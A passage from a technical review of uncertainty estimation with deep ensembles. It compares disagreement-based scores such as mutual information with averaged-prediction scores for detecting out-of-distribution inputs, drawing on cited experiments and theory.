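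But these figures are hard to reconcile with the large disagreement on iNaturalist. *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible et al., 2025) proves that the mutual information of $M$ members is at least $2(\mathrm{PDS}-1)^2/M^2$ nats. With five members and a mean PDS of 4.06, the mean mutual information on iNaturalist is therefore at least 0.75 nats. Mutual information also cannot exceed $\log \mathrm{PDS}$. (It is the members' mean KL divergence from their average, which is no larger than their mean divergence from any other distribution. If that other distribution is proportional to the highest probability any member gives each class, no member's divergence from it exceeds $\log \mathrm{PDS}$.) The validation images have a mean PDS of 1.54, so their mean mutual information is at most 0.43 nats. A score whose means differ this much could have an AUROC of 0.586, but only with a very odd distribution.

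The mean confidence of the members raises the same doubt. It did much worse than the confidence of the average on iNaturalist, 0.809 against 0.960, which can only happen if the members disagree substantially. But the two entropies gave nearly identical results, as one would expect if the members hardly disagreed. The rows may describe different ensembles, as the SED rows in the main comparison do, or the calculation may contain an error. Either way, the result is weak evidence against mutual information.

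*DISCO* also used the two scores to pick 100 questions that a pool of earlier models disagreed on, and then estimated a language model's accuracy on a much longer test from its answers to those questions. The two scores did about equally well. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the mean error was 1.07 percentage points with PDS, 1.30 with mutual information and 1.81 with random questions. The two scores ranked the models equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.987. The pool contained hundreds of models of different designs, so they disagreed without being made to. The experiment does not test whether either score detects unfamiliar inputs.

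*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), which has the same first author, returned to detection with an ensemble that was diverse without special training. Its five members were CLIP models, which match images to text. Two were trained on the same dataset, and the other three each on a different one. The task was to distinguish cut-outs of the main object in an ImageNet photograph from cut-outs of the background, with the background as the OOD class. Apart from a score that needs the correct label, the average member entropy did best, with an AUROC of 0.896. The confidence of the averaged prediction did clearly worse, though still above 0.8. The comparison did not include PDS or mutual information. The average member entropy measures only how uncertain each member's prediction is, so a score that ignores disagreement could beat the confidence of the averaged prediction even in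 an ensemble with varied training data.

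## Why the averaged score often detects unfamiliar inputs better

Xia and Bouganis had already found in 2022 that the uncertainty shared by the members of an ordinary deep ensemble detects unfamiliar photographs better than their disagreement does. They trained five copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 200 of ImageNet's classes (ImageNet-200). Unlike the ImageNet ensemble on which PDS failed, these five networks shared no layers, so a common backbone cannot explain the result.

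The nine OOD sets included plants and animals from iNaturalist, textures, colonoscopy frames, slides of bowel tissue, random noise, and classes closely related to the familiar ones. The table also gives the false positive rate at 95% true positives, where lower is better.

| Score | Mean AUROC, nine sets | Mean false positive rate | AUROC, iNaturalist | False positive rate, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
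| Entropy of one network | 0.860 | 62% | 0.896 | 59% |
| Confidence of the average | 0.867 | 64% | 0.900 | 59% |
| Entropy of the average | 0.882 | 58% | 0.911 | 57% |
| Average member entropy | 0.881 | 57% | 0.917 | 52% |
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 79% | 0.820 | 90% |

Mutual information, computed from five networks, detected unfamiliar inputs less well than the entropy of a single network's prediction. On iNaturalist, it missed nine out of ten unfamiliar images. The average entropy of the members' predictions worked as well as the entropy of their averaged prediction, even though only the latter includes disagreement between members.

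Mutual information did best on one set, ImageNet-O, which consists of images that a trained network had classified confidently. Xia and Bouganis suspect that such images make each member confident, which allows their predictions to contradict one another. They point to a similar effect in machine translation, where measures of disagreement detect when overconfident models copy an unfamiliar sentence instead of translating it.

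### Unsure members have little room to disagree

Every member made a confident prediction for the strange animal of input 4, but one member predicted a different class from the rest. For most real photographs of unknown classes, each member instead predicts with low confidence. A plausible reason is that these photographs lack the features that would push one class's logit far above the others.

Xia and Bouganis explain the poor showing of mutual information by this doubt. Members must disagree confidently for mutual information to be high, so members that are individually unsure have less room for it. The entropy of the average cannot exceed $\log C$, and therefore

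$$\text{mutual information} \le \log C - \text{average member entropy}.$$

If every member has an entropy of 0.611 nats over two classes, as with a prediction of (0.7, 0.3), mutual information can be at most 0.082 nats. This entropy limit rarely matters with 200 classes. The mutual information of five members can never exceed 1.61 nats, and the entropy limit is lower than that only when the average member entropy exceeds 3.69 nats.

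The more important reason is probably that unsure members tend to be unsure about the same classes. Suppose that the members' logits differ from a common set of logits only by small, independent random amounts with variance $s^2$. The approximation that Toure and Stephens use for mutual information then becomes

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{s^2}{2}\Big(1-\sum_c \bar p_c^{\,2}\Big).$$

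The bracketed term is the chance that two labels drawn from the averaged prediction differ. It is 0.8 if the prediction is spread evenly over five classes and 0.98 if it is spread evenly over fifty. Entropy rises from 1.61 to 3.91 nats between the two, but mutual information rises by less than a quarter. Unless the logits also vary more on unfamiliar images, mutual information barely distinguishes an image that might belong to a few classes from one that fits none.

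Disagreement between members can even be higher for a familiar input than for an unfamiliar one. Suppose that a five-member ensemble trained on 200 classes sees a husky, a familiar dog that looks much like a malamute. Three members give "husky" 0.9 and "malamute" 0.1, and the other two do the reverse. The ensemble then sees a machine part unlike anything in its training data. Each member spreads its probability evenly over 20 classes, 18 that all five members share and two that no other member chooses.

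| | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar husky | 0.680 | 0.325 | 0.355 |
| Unfamiliar machine part | 3.157 | 2.996 | 0.161 |

Mutual information ranks the husky as the less familiar image, while both entropies get the order right by a wide margin.

The ImageNet-200 ensemble behaved much like this. Xia and Bouganis plotted mutual information against average member entropy and found that mutual information varied far less, so the entropy of the average depended mostly on average member entropy. Unfamiliar images with very high average member entropy had quite low mutual information. Among images with the same average member entropy, mutual information was similar for familiar and unfamiliar images. Only the texture photographs had slightly higher mutual information than the familiar images, and the entropy of the average detected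 them better than average member entropy did. On iNaturalist, adding mutual information to average member entropy raised the false positive rate from 52% to 57%.

### Comparing images at the same level of doubt

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether disagreement between members adds any information about whether an input is unfamiliar. They used the squared-error version of the decomposition to split the uncertainty of the averaged prediction into the variance between members and the members' average uncertainty. They examined ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The shifted images had the same classes as the training images but came from newly collected test sets or another source of photographs, or were artificially damaged, for example with blur or fog.

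Variance was higher on the shifted images, as the usual account predicts. Abe and colleagues then compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were, on average, equally unsure. The two distributions of variance were almost identical, whereas the shifted images would still have had higher variance if disagreement were a separate sign of unfamiliarity. In their main examples, the expected variance at a given level of average uncertainty differed by about 1% between familiar and shifted images. A few combinations of network and artificial damage showed sizeable differences, including one network on images with the strongest random noise, but with no consistent pattern.

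This result is compatible with disagreement rising on unfamiliar inputs. It rules out the idea that the rise gives evidence beyond the members' own doubt. Write $A$ for the average member uncertainty and $I$ for the disagreement. If $I$ has the same distribution at each value of $A$ for both kinds of image, that distribution cancels from the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(A, I \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{P(A, I \mid \text{familiar})} = \frac{P(A \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{P(A \mid \text{familiar})}.$$

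No detector that uses both quantities can then beat the best detector that uses $A$ alone. Disagreement would be only a noisy measure of the members' uncertainty, and adding it to the score would at best leave detection unchanged. The match in the experiments was only approximate, so disagreement may still help a little on some kinds of images, as it did on textures.

Abe and colleagues compared this with a Gaussian process, a model whose exact Bayesian posterior is easy to compute. They fitted it to 25 noisy points between 0 and 5 and examined its predictions between −5 and 0, where it had no data. The posterior variance was much higher there than near the data, even at points with equal noise. They conclude that the members of a deep ensemble should not be treated as true samples from a posterior, and they advise caution about using ensembles to separate the sources of uncertainty. The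 comparison somewhat favors the Gaussian process, because the noise in its regression problem is a known function, separate from the model's uncertainty about the curve, whereas a classifier expresses both through the same class probabilities.

For squared error, the variance between members equals the amount by which the averaged prediction improves on the members' average error. Abe and colleagues compared these improvements, image by image, with those from replacing a small network with a single larger one. The larger network performed about as well overall as an ensemble of four small ones, and the two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newer test set for the same classes. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect each member's limited capacity rather than a lack of data.

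### Two components that rise and fall together

If disagreement mostly follows the members' doubt, the estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should rank inputs in nearly the same order. Mucsányi and colleagues compared these rankings for deep ensembles and eleven other methods that produce a spread of predictions. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between average member entropy (the aleatoric estimate) and mutual information (the epistemic estimate) was between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

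Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rare in ImageNet. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues correlated the methods' epistemic estimates with the entropy of human labels instead of the estimated aleatoric uncertainty. The correlation was at most 0.45. They conclude that the higher figures come from the decomposition, not the data.

These numbers probably overstate the gap. Human labels are a noisy measure of ambiguity and contain many ties, both of which lower the correlation. The epistemic estimates in this second calculation also came from a different decomposition. Even so, two scores with a correlation of 0.99 give nearly the same ranking.

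The formula with the logit variance $s^2$ suggests why this happens. If $s^2$ is about the same for every image, mutual information depends only on how spread out the prediction is, which also determines the entropy. Mucsányi and colleagues give a similar reason, that both estimates come from the same logits. When they instead paired the entropy of a single network with the Mahalanobis score, which uses the network's internal features, the correlation was only 0.15.

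They also tested how well each component detects artificially damaged ImageNet images. The average member entropy almost always did better than mutual information, although people commonly think it should be ignored on unfamiliar inputs. With MC dropout, the disagreement scores detected mild damage as well as the others did, but fell behind as the damage worsened. One would expect this if severe damage makes the individual predictions very flat.

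### An ensemble as several detectors

The average member entropy doesn't measure disagreement among members, but it still detected unfamiliar inputs better than the entropy of one network, with a mean AUROC of 0.881 against 0.860 on the nine OOD sets. Xia and Bouganis explain the gain by treating each member as an imperfect detector whose score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Networks from separate training runs make some of their mistakes on different images, so averaging their scores corrects some of those mistakes, just as averaging predictions improves classification.

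If each member's uncertainty score is rescaled into a probability that the input is OOD, the log loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the members' average log loss, because minus the logarithm is convex. For example, if two members give an unfamiliar image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their losses average 0.655, while the averaged probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.511. This guarantee applies only to log loss and only relative to the members' average, so it does not prove that averaging must raise AUROC.

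This explanation still depends on the members being different. Averaging helps because they fail on different images, and it doesn't require measuring how much they disagree on any one image.

It also implies that a better score for single networks should make a better score for the ensemble. Xia and Bouganis tried the energy score,

$$-\log \sum_{k=1}^{C} \exp(z_k),$$

which is higher when the logits are low. Logits of (10, 9) and (2, 1) produce the same class probabilities, but their energies are −10.31 and −2.31, so energy retains information that the softmax function discards. The energy of one network had a mean AUROC of 0.886 and a mean false positive rate of 48%, which already beat the entropy of the five-network average. Averaging the energies of all five improved the results to 0.902 and 43%, the best in the comparison.

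On the classes most closely related to ImageNet-200, the average energy did worse than the entropy of the average, with an AUROC of 0.776 compared with 0.797. Even so, energy's overall success does not fit neatly with either side of the argument about averaged predictions, because the average energy cannot be calculated from the averaged prediction or from the members' disagreement.

### From CIFAR-10 to pretrained networks

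On smaller image datasets, the two scores are much closer. Mukhoti and colleagues trained five-network ensembles on CIFAR-10 and averaged the AUROCs over 25 runs.

| OOD images | Entropy of one network | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.921 | 0.913 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.901 | 0.909 |

The entropy of the average was slightly better on two of the sets, and mutual information was slightly better on the third, Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. One likely reason for the small differences is that CIFAR-10 is easy. The ensembles classified 96.6% of its test images correctly, compared with 83.7% for the ensemble on ImageNet-200. The members are confident and agree on most CIFAR-10 images, so an unfamiliar image stands out by either measure.

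These experiments used networks trained from scratch, but developers now usually fine-tune a pretrained network. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four copies of a small pretrained image network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The AUROC was 0.819 for the entropy of the average and 0.825 for mutual information.

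Turkoglu and colleagues also tested their own, more efficient ensemble. It splits each weight matrix of the pretrained network into directions, which all members share, and scaling factors, which each member trains separately. For this ensemble, entropy scored higher than mutual information, at 0.839 against 0.827. They nevertheless describe mutual information as the more informative score for OOD detection, although it scored higher only for the ordinary ensemble, by 0.006 in a single run.

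In the ordinary ensemble, the mean entropy of the averaged prediction rose from 0.451 on familiar images to 1.247 on unfamiliar ones. Disagreement contributed 0.244 to this rise and the members' own uncertainty 0.552. In the less resource-intensive ensemble, disagreement contributed only 0.019 to a rise of 1.150. Its members gave almost the same predictions, yet the entropy of their averaged prediction detected unfamiliar images better than the ordinary ensemble's did. The mutual information was tiny but still separated the two sets fairly well, probably because it rose and fell with the members' own uncertainty.

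Turkoglu and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2-7B, a language model about 300 times larger than the image network, but they measured its accuracy and calibration, not how well it detected unfamiliar inputs. Their comparison of the two scores therefore provides little evidence about the largest pretrained models.

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses satellite images to test ensembles of several output heads on one network. With ordinary training, the heads can detect unfamiliar images reasonably well through their confidence, even though their predictions remain highly correlated. Training the heads to disagree raised the AUROC of mutual information by 0.021 to 0.027 for one type of network.

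Two other recent papers favour mutual information, but neither compares it with the averaged score. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) found that mutual information detected OOD inputs best among several epistemic scores, with CIFAR-10, ImageNet or photographs of food as the familiar data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports the same for CIFAR-10 and warns that the ranking may depend on the kind of shift.

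Hospital records provide a clearer counterexample. Toure and Stephens trained an ensemble of five networks on 44 features of intensive-care patients and used newborns as the OOD group. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for the confidence of the averaged prediction. They trained only one such ensemble, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But clinical outcomes are often hard to predict even for familiar patients. If that is true here, many familiar records would have low averaged confidence, and mutual information would have the advantage that the argument about noisy data predicts.

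### What a detection test can show

Most image benchmarks contain few familiar inputs of this kind. The AUROC is an average over the familiar images, so if a fraction $f$ of them is ambiguous,

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-f)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{clear}} + f\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{ambiguous}}.$$

Suppose a score separates unfamiliar images from clear familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.95, but from ambiguous familiar ones with an AUROC of only 0.5, which is no better than guessing. If 2% of the familiar images are ambiguous, the overall AUROC is 0.941, so the failure barely lowers it. If half are ambiguous, as in Dirty-MNIST, the overall AUROC is 0.725. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) describes the same pattern in the literature, where noisy familiar data can explain why the entropy of the average detects unfamiliar inputs poorly, while mutual information gives promising but not optimal results on curated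 datasets.

The success of average member entropy also shows that its usual name, aleatoric uncertainty, is misleading on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that five networks are all unsure about a photograph of an orchid because none of their classes fits it. If their developer added orchids as a class and trained on enough labelled examples, this doubt would largely disappear. The doubt is therefore epistemic if that means uncertainty that further data can reduce, but the decomposition counts it as aleatoric because the members agree. The averaged score includes this doubt, which mutual information omits. However, it can give the same value to a blurred photograph of a familiar animal, on which more training would not help.

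Good detection therefore does not show that a score measures ignorance. A score that measured only image sharpness would detect severe blur well, whatever the network had learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that, conversely, even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. As a model learns from more and more familiar data, its posterior can concentrate on a single explanation, and its epistemic uncertainty then disappears, even for inputs from other sources. This argument assumes that familiar data determine the model's predictions on all inputs. In a flexible network, many settings of the weights may agree on all the familiar inputs and still differ on others, in which case some epistemic uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs would remain.

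## When members agree without knowing

Networks that fit the familiar data equally well can differ on unfamiliar inputs, but they are not guaranteed to. Suppose all five members of an ensemble output (0.95, 0.05) for an animal that none of them was trained on. The confidence of the average is 0.95, mutual information is 0 and PDS is 1, the same values as for a clear photograph of a cat with the same outputs. A better formula can recover disagreement that averaging discards, but here the members don't disagree, so any score computed from their class probabilities is the same for the unfamiliar animal and the cat.

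Members can also all make similarly uncertain predictions, as on input 3, where the averaged score still indicates uncertainty but mutual information and PDS do not. Agreement between members therefore weakens the scores that rely on disagreement more than it weakens the averaged score.

### Why random starts need not sample the posterior

A sample from the posterior should contain each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. Ordinary training instead moves to a nearby peak of the posterior and stays there. D'Angelo and Fortuin point out that a proper sampling method adds random noise of a specific size at each step, which keeps the weights moving among all the plausible settings, and that deep ensembles leave this noise out. The members then differ only because of their starting weights, the randomness of small-batch training, and the number of peaks within reach.

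The share of ensemble members in a basin does not track that basin's posterior probability. If 90% of random starts lead to a basin that holds 10% of the posterior probability, about 90% of the members will end up there, however many networks the developer trains. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) notes that deep ensembles do not converge to the true posterior even with infinitely many members. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) adds that the variety among members also depends on the optimiser and its settings, which have nothing to do with what the data leave uncertain.

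By contrast, the Gaussian process described earlier, which uses exact inference, had a much higher variance away from its data than near them, because its formula compares each new input with the training inputs. With the same kernel and a single noise-free training point, the variance at distance $d$ is $1-\exp(-d^2)$, which is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. Disagreement between networks is calculated without that comparison. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests networks that stand in for engineering simulations, concludes that developers must check empirically whether the members respond differently on unfamiliar inputs.

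Members can also have different weights and still make the same predictions. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so a layer of five neurons has 120 equivalent settings. In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Rügamer (2026) proves that the weights of networks with one hidden layer can remain uncertain even when unlimited data have determined the function.

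If such a network has exactly as many neurons as the function needs, its posterior and a deep ensemble both approach an equal mixture of the swapped copies. In this special case the ensemble matches the posterior, and its members rightly agree everywhere. If the network has spare neurons, one neuron's work can be divided among several in infinitely many ways, and the posterior spreads over all of them. Rügamer expects an ensemble to miss part of this spread, but the missing part does not affect predictions. Both results assume that the data determine the function, so they do not cover inputs where the data leave it undetermined.

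### Ignorance that familiar data cannot reduce

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem of the latter sort. The input is either 0 or 1. At input 0, every label is a fair coin flip. At input 1, each label equals the same hidden bit $J$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, where $J$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training data come from input 0, and the task is to predict a label at input 1.

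The training data carry no information about $J$, so the correct Bayesian prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of $\log 2$. Someone who knew $J$ would still face the noise, whose entropy is $h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log(1-\varepsilon)$. The true mutual information is therefore

$$\log 2 - h(\varepsilon).$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. A million more examples from input 0 would leave it unchanged, but ten labels from input 1 would reduce it to at most 0.006 nats, by Young's bound.

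Young uses the example to argue against the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that vanishes with more training data. If "more" means more from the same source, the 0.368 nats are not epistemic by that definition, although they are by the standard measure. Defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that *suitable* data would remove avoids the contradiction, but requires specifying which data are suitable.

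Adding familiar data can even increase the uncertainty about an unfamiliar input. In another of Young's examples, two Gaussian processes are identical wherever there are data and differ in amplitude elsewhere. Increasing the number of familiar data points from 2 to 32 raised the mutual information at a point outside their range from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. The extra data sharpened each process's prediction there, so the prediction depended more on which process was used.

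### When training removes the disagreement

Young's collapse theorem concerns networks that developers train in advance on a great many simulated problems. Each problem has its own hidden $J$, its own data and the correct answer to its query, and the network learns to go from the data to the answer. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The network can represent the correct Bayesian prediction, and no other prediction has as low an expected log loss.
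- With enough training, the network comes arbitrarily close to that prediction, whatever its random seed.
- The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and it is zero when all the members predict the same thing.

Every member approaches the same prediction, so their disagreement approaches zero however many members the ensemble has. The true mutual information is a property of the problem, so it does not change.

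Young tested this on the two-input problem with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ensembles of eight small networks. The ensembles' estimated mutual information averaged 0.231 nats early in training and 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training, while the true value stayed at 0.3681. In a faithful sample from the posterior, roughly half the members would have output 0.1 and the rest 0.9. The log loss favors an output of 0.5 instead, so all the members learned to predict values close to 0.5.

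If every member outputs (0.5, 0.5), the entropy of the average is 0.693 nats, which equals the true total uncertainty. The decomposition attributes all of it to noise, although more than half is ignorance of $J$. In this case the averaged score is less misleading than the decomposition, even though it cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

The members of an ordinary deep ensemble, by contrast, all train on the same dataset. On the two-input problem, they would be trained on labels only at input 0, so the loss would not constrain their outputs at input 1. Each member's prediction there would depend on how that network happened to extrapolate.

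### When disagreement depends on the starting weights

Young's other theorem covers this situation for linear models. The prediction is $x^\top w$, there are more weights than training examples, and the labels have no noise, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Each member starts from random weights $w_0$, drawn independently with variance $\alpha^2$, and follows the gradient of the squared error to the end. Training changes only those directions of $w$ that affect the predictions on the training data. Let $P_N$ be the projection onto all the other directions. The members' final predictions at an input $x$ then have variance

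$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x\rVert^2.$$

For example, suppose there are two weights and a single training example, $x = (1, 0)$ with label 3. Training sets the first weight to 3 and doesn't change the second. At the input $(1, 2)$, each member predicts 3 plus twice its own initial second weight, so the variance is $4\alpha^2$. With the same data, this is 0.04 if the developer chose $\alpha = 0.1$ and 4 if they chose $\alpha = 1$.

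A Bayesian who gives each weight a prior variance of $\tau^2$ would calculate a variance of $\tau^2\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$. The ensemble's estimate is therefore wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, which can be arbitrarily large or small. Young checked the formula with 256-member ensembles of 60-weight models trained on 20 examples. The median error was 1.9%, and the ensemble variance matched the Bayesian one only where $\alpha$ equaled $\tau$.

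Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure and not the epistemic uncertainty, which is true of the size of the disagreement. But the factor $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ is the same for every input, so the ensemble still ranks inputs exactly as this Bayesian would. A detection test depends only on the ranking, so it would not reveal the error in size. The ranking could fail under a prior that makes some directions more likely than others.

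Young places a deep ensemble trained once on one dataset closer to this second theorem than to the collapse theorem, and expects ensembles in practice, with early stopping and tuned starting weights, to fall between the two. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2023) gives a counterpart to the linear result for networks. It shows that a sufficiently wide network trained for regression ends up as a fixed kernel predictor shifted by the function it started from, so the random start still affects the final predictions. Neither of Young's theorems covers an ensemble of classifiers of ordinary width trained on one dataset with cross-entropy, so experiments are needed to find out how much its members disagree, and where.

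### What ordinary disagreement estimates

Jain and Bates give a more favourable account that does not treat the members as posterior samples. They start from the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result would change with different data. It randomly reweights the training examples many times and retrains the model each time. They prove that the mutual information among the retrained models approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows.

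A retrained network differs from the others because of its reweighted data and because of its random seed. Jain and Bates split the bootstrap estimate accordingly. Write $\hat p(b,s)$ for the prediction of a network trained on reweighted dataset $b$ with seed $s$. The part due to seeds is

$$\mathbb{E}_b\Big[H\big(\mathbb{E}_s\,\hat p(b,s)\big)-\mathbb{E}_s\,H\big(\hat p(b,s)\big)\Big],$$

which is the mutual information of a deep ensemble trained on one reweighted dataset, averaged over the datasets. The rest is due to the data. They trained a deep ensemble on each of several reweighted datasets and another on the original data, with ten networks per ensemble (four for ImageNet).

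| Task | Data part relative to seed part | Ordinary ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation with seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seeds contributed about two to five times as much as the data, and an ordinary deep ensemble captured most of the seeds' contribution. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture the larger share of an asymptotically correct estimate.

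The measurements support that conclusion less well than it seems. The proof assumes that the data identify a single best setting of the parameters and that training finds it. Under those conditions the seed would make no difference, and the whole bootstrap estimate would come from the data. A large seed part is therefore a sign that the networks do not meet the conditions under which the estimate is known to be correct. Jain and Bates concede that identifiability is a tenuous assumption for deep networks. The experiments do show that disagreement in a deep ensemble mostly measures how much the outcome of training depends on chance. This dependence may well be larger where data are scarce, but it is different from the uncertainty due to limited data, and Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce it more effectively than collecting data.

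### Less disagreement in larger networks

If the outcome of training depends less on chance in larger networks, their ensembles will disagree less, regardless of how much the networks have learned. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) begins with a case where disagreement must shrink, in which each "member" is itself the average of $k$ networks. The variance between such averages is $1/k$ of the variance between networks, so a standard deviation of 0.2 falls to 0.05 for averages of 16. The networks disagree as much as before, but nearly all of their disagreement is now within the groups, so comparing the groups' averages cannot detect it.

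Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, their mutual information on photographs of house numbers fell, and its AUROC for detecting those photographs slowly fell too. There were also fewer groups, which by itself lowers the measured disagreement, so group size was not the only cause of the drop in mutual information.

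Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network resembles such a group because its layers average over many units. In ten-member ensembles of simple networks trained on MNIST, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, on both digits and images of clothing, while accuracy hardly changed. Yet the AUROC for detecting the clothing rose slightly. As in the linear model, the size of the disagreement changed a great deal without making the ranking worse. That may depend on the task, since earlier work that Kirsch cites found that detection deteriorated markedly for similar ensembles trained on CIFAR-10.

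Kirsch searched a single wide network for ten subsets of its weights that still fitted the training data but differed from one another as much as possible. These ten subnetworks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. Because the search rewarded differences, the result shows that a wide network contains varied subnetworks, but not that it works by averaging them. Kirsch says the evidence is consistent with that hypothesis but does not prove it.

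Huang, Lam and Zhang's result suggests that infinitely wide networks learn the same function only if they start from nearly the same function, for example because their initial outputs are all close to zero. Otherwise, differences between the starting functions shift the final ones. Kirsch also appeals to the theory of infinitely wide networks, but the claim that training leads every random start to the same function seems too simple.

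### Graph networks whose members barely differ

The strongest evidence of missing disagreement comes from graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected objects, or nodes, such as road junctions or the atoms of a molecule. In the common message-passing design, each node repeatedly updates its features using those of its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested five-member ensembles on eight datasets. For classification, the ensembles gave the correct labels less than 1% more probability than a single network, compared with about 20% in well-known studies of image classifiers. For regression, the gain was typically about 5%. Mutual information rarely exceeded a tenth of the largest possible entropy, and ten-member ensembles gave similar results.

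Close agreement between ensemble members is not a problem if their predictions are accurate. Results on one of the eight tasks, predicting traffic speeds at unmeasured points of a road network, suggest that they were not. Vieira and colleagues scored each method by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower for better predictions and rises steeply for confident but wrong ones.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood |
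|---|---|
| Same prediction everywhere | 1.37 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 |
| Gaussian process on the road network | 0.98 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant prediction did, but it was so overconfident that its overall score was far worse. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes highest at the measured points, whereas the Gaussian process's uncertainty grew with distance from them. Speeds vary smoothly along roads, which suits a Gaussian process, so the Bayesian graph network is the fairer comparison. Its result shows that the message-passing design does not by itself rule out useful uncertainty estimates.

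Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to smoothness. All the members fit the measured points, so their predictions coincide there. If message passing also keeps each member's predictions similar between neighbours, the members cannot drift far apart before they reach the next measured point. Define the roughness of a set of predictions as the sum of squared differences across all connections in the graph. If the members fit the measured points exactly and their expected roughness is at most $\rho$, their variance, summed over all nodes, is at most

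$$\frac{\rho-\rho_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\rho_{\min}$ is the least roughness possible for a fit to the measured points, and $\lambda$ is larger when the other nodes are better connected to the measured ones. On a single road with measurements at both ends and a spare roughness, $\rho-\rho_{\min}$, of 0.02, one unmeasured point in between gives $\lambda = 2$ and a variance of at most 0.01. With nine unmeasured points, $\lambda$ is about 0.098, and their total variance can reach 0.20. A wide gap in the measurements thus allows the members to disagree more, but the bound does not guarantee that they will.

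Averaging the members' weights to form one network generally gave worse predictions than a single member. This suggests that the members had considerably different weights but nearly the same function, much as one would expect from Rügamer's analysis.

### Making members disagree

D'Angelo and Fortuin try to repair the sampling directly. In their repulsive ensembles, the members train together, and each step for the weights $w_i$ of member $i$ has two parts:

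$$\nabla_{w_i}\log p(w_i\mid\mathcal{D})\;-\;\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{w_i}k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}.$$

The first part moves the weights towards higher posterior probability, as ordinary training does. In the second part, $k$ measures how similar two members are, and its gradient pushes each member away from similar ones. As the number of members grows without limit, the ensemble converges to the true posterior. Because different weights can give the same function, D'Angelo and Fortuin also apply the repulsion to the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs.

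On a toy regression problem, an ensemble with repulsion between its members' outputs gave predictions close to a nearly exact posterior, including in the gap between two clusters of data. An ordinary ensemble and one with repulsion between weights both underestimated the uncertainty in that gap. The results on images were mixed. The table shows AUROCs for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, with handwritten digits as the OOD images, and on CIFAR-10, with house numbers.

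| Ensemble | Fashion-MNIST, entropy of the average | Fashion-MNIST, disagreement | CIFAR-10, entropy of the average | CIFAR-10, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.958 | 0.975 | 0.843 | 0.736 |
| Repulsion between weights | 0.960 | 0.970 | 0.838 | 0.735 |
| Repulsion between outputs | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.791 | 0.758 |

Repulsion between outputs improved detection by disagreement on both datasets. But on CIFAR-10 it worsened detection by the averaged score even more, and the ordinary ensemble's averaged score still gave the best result. Repulsion also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.6% to 84.9%. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* cites this and later work as evidence that ensembles with convergence guarantees do not outperform ordinary ones.

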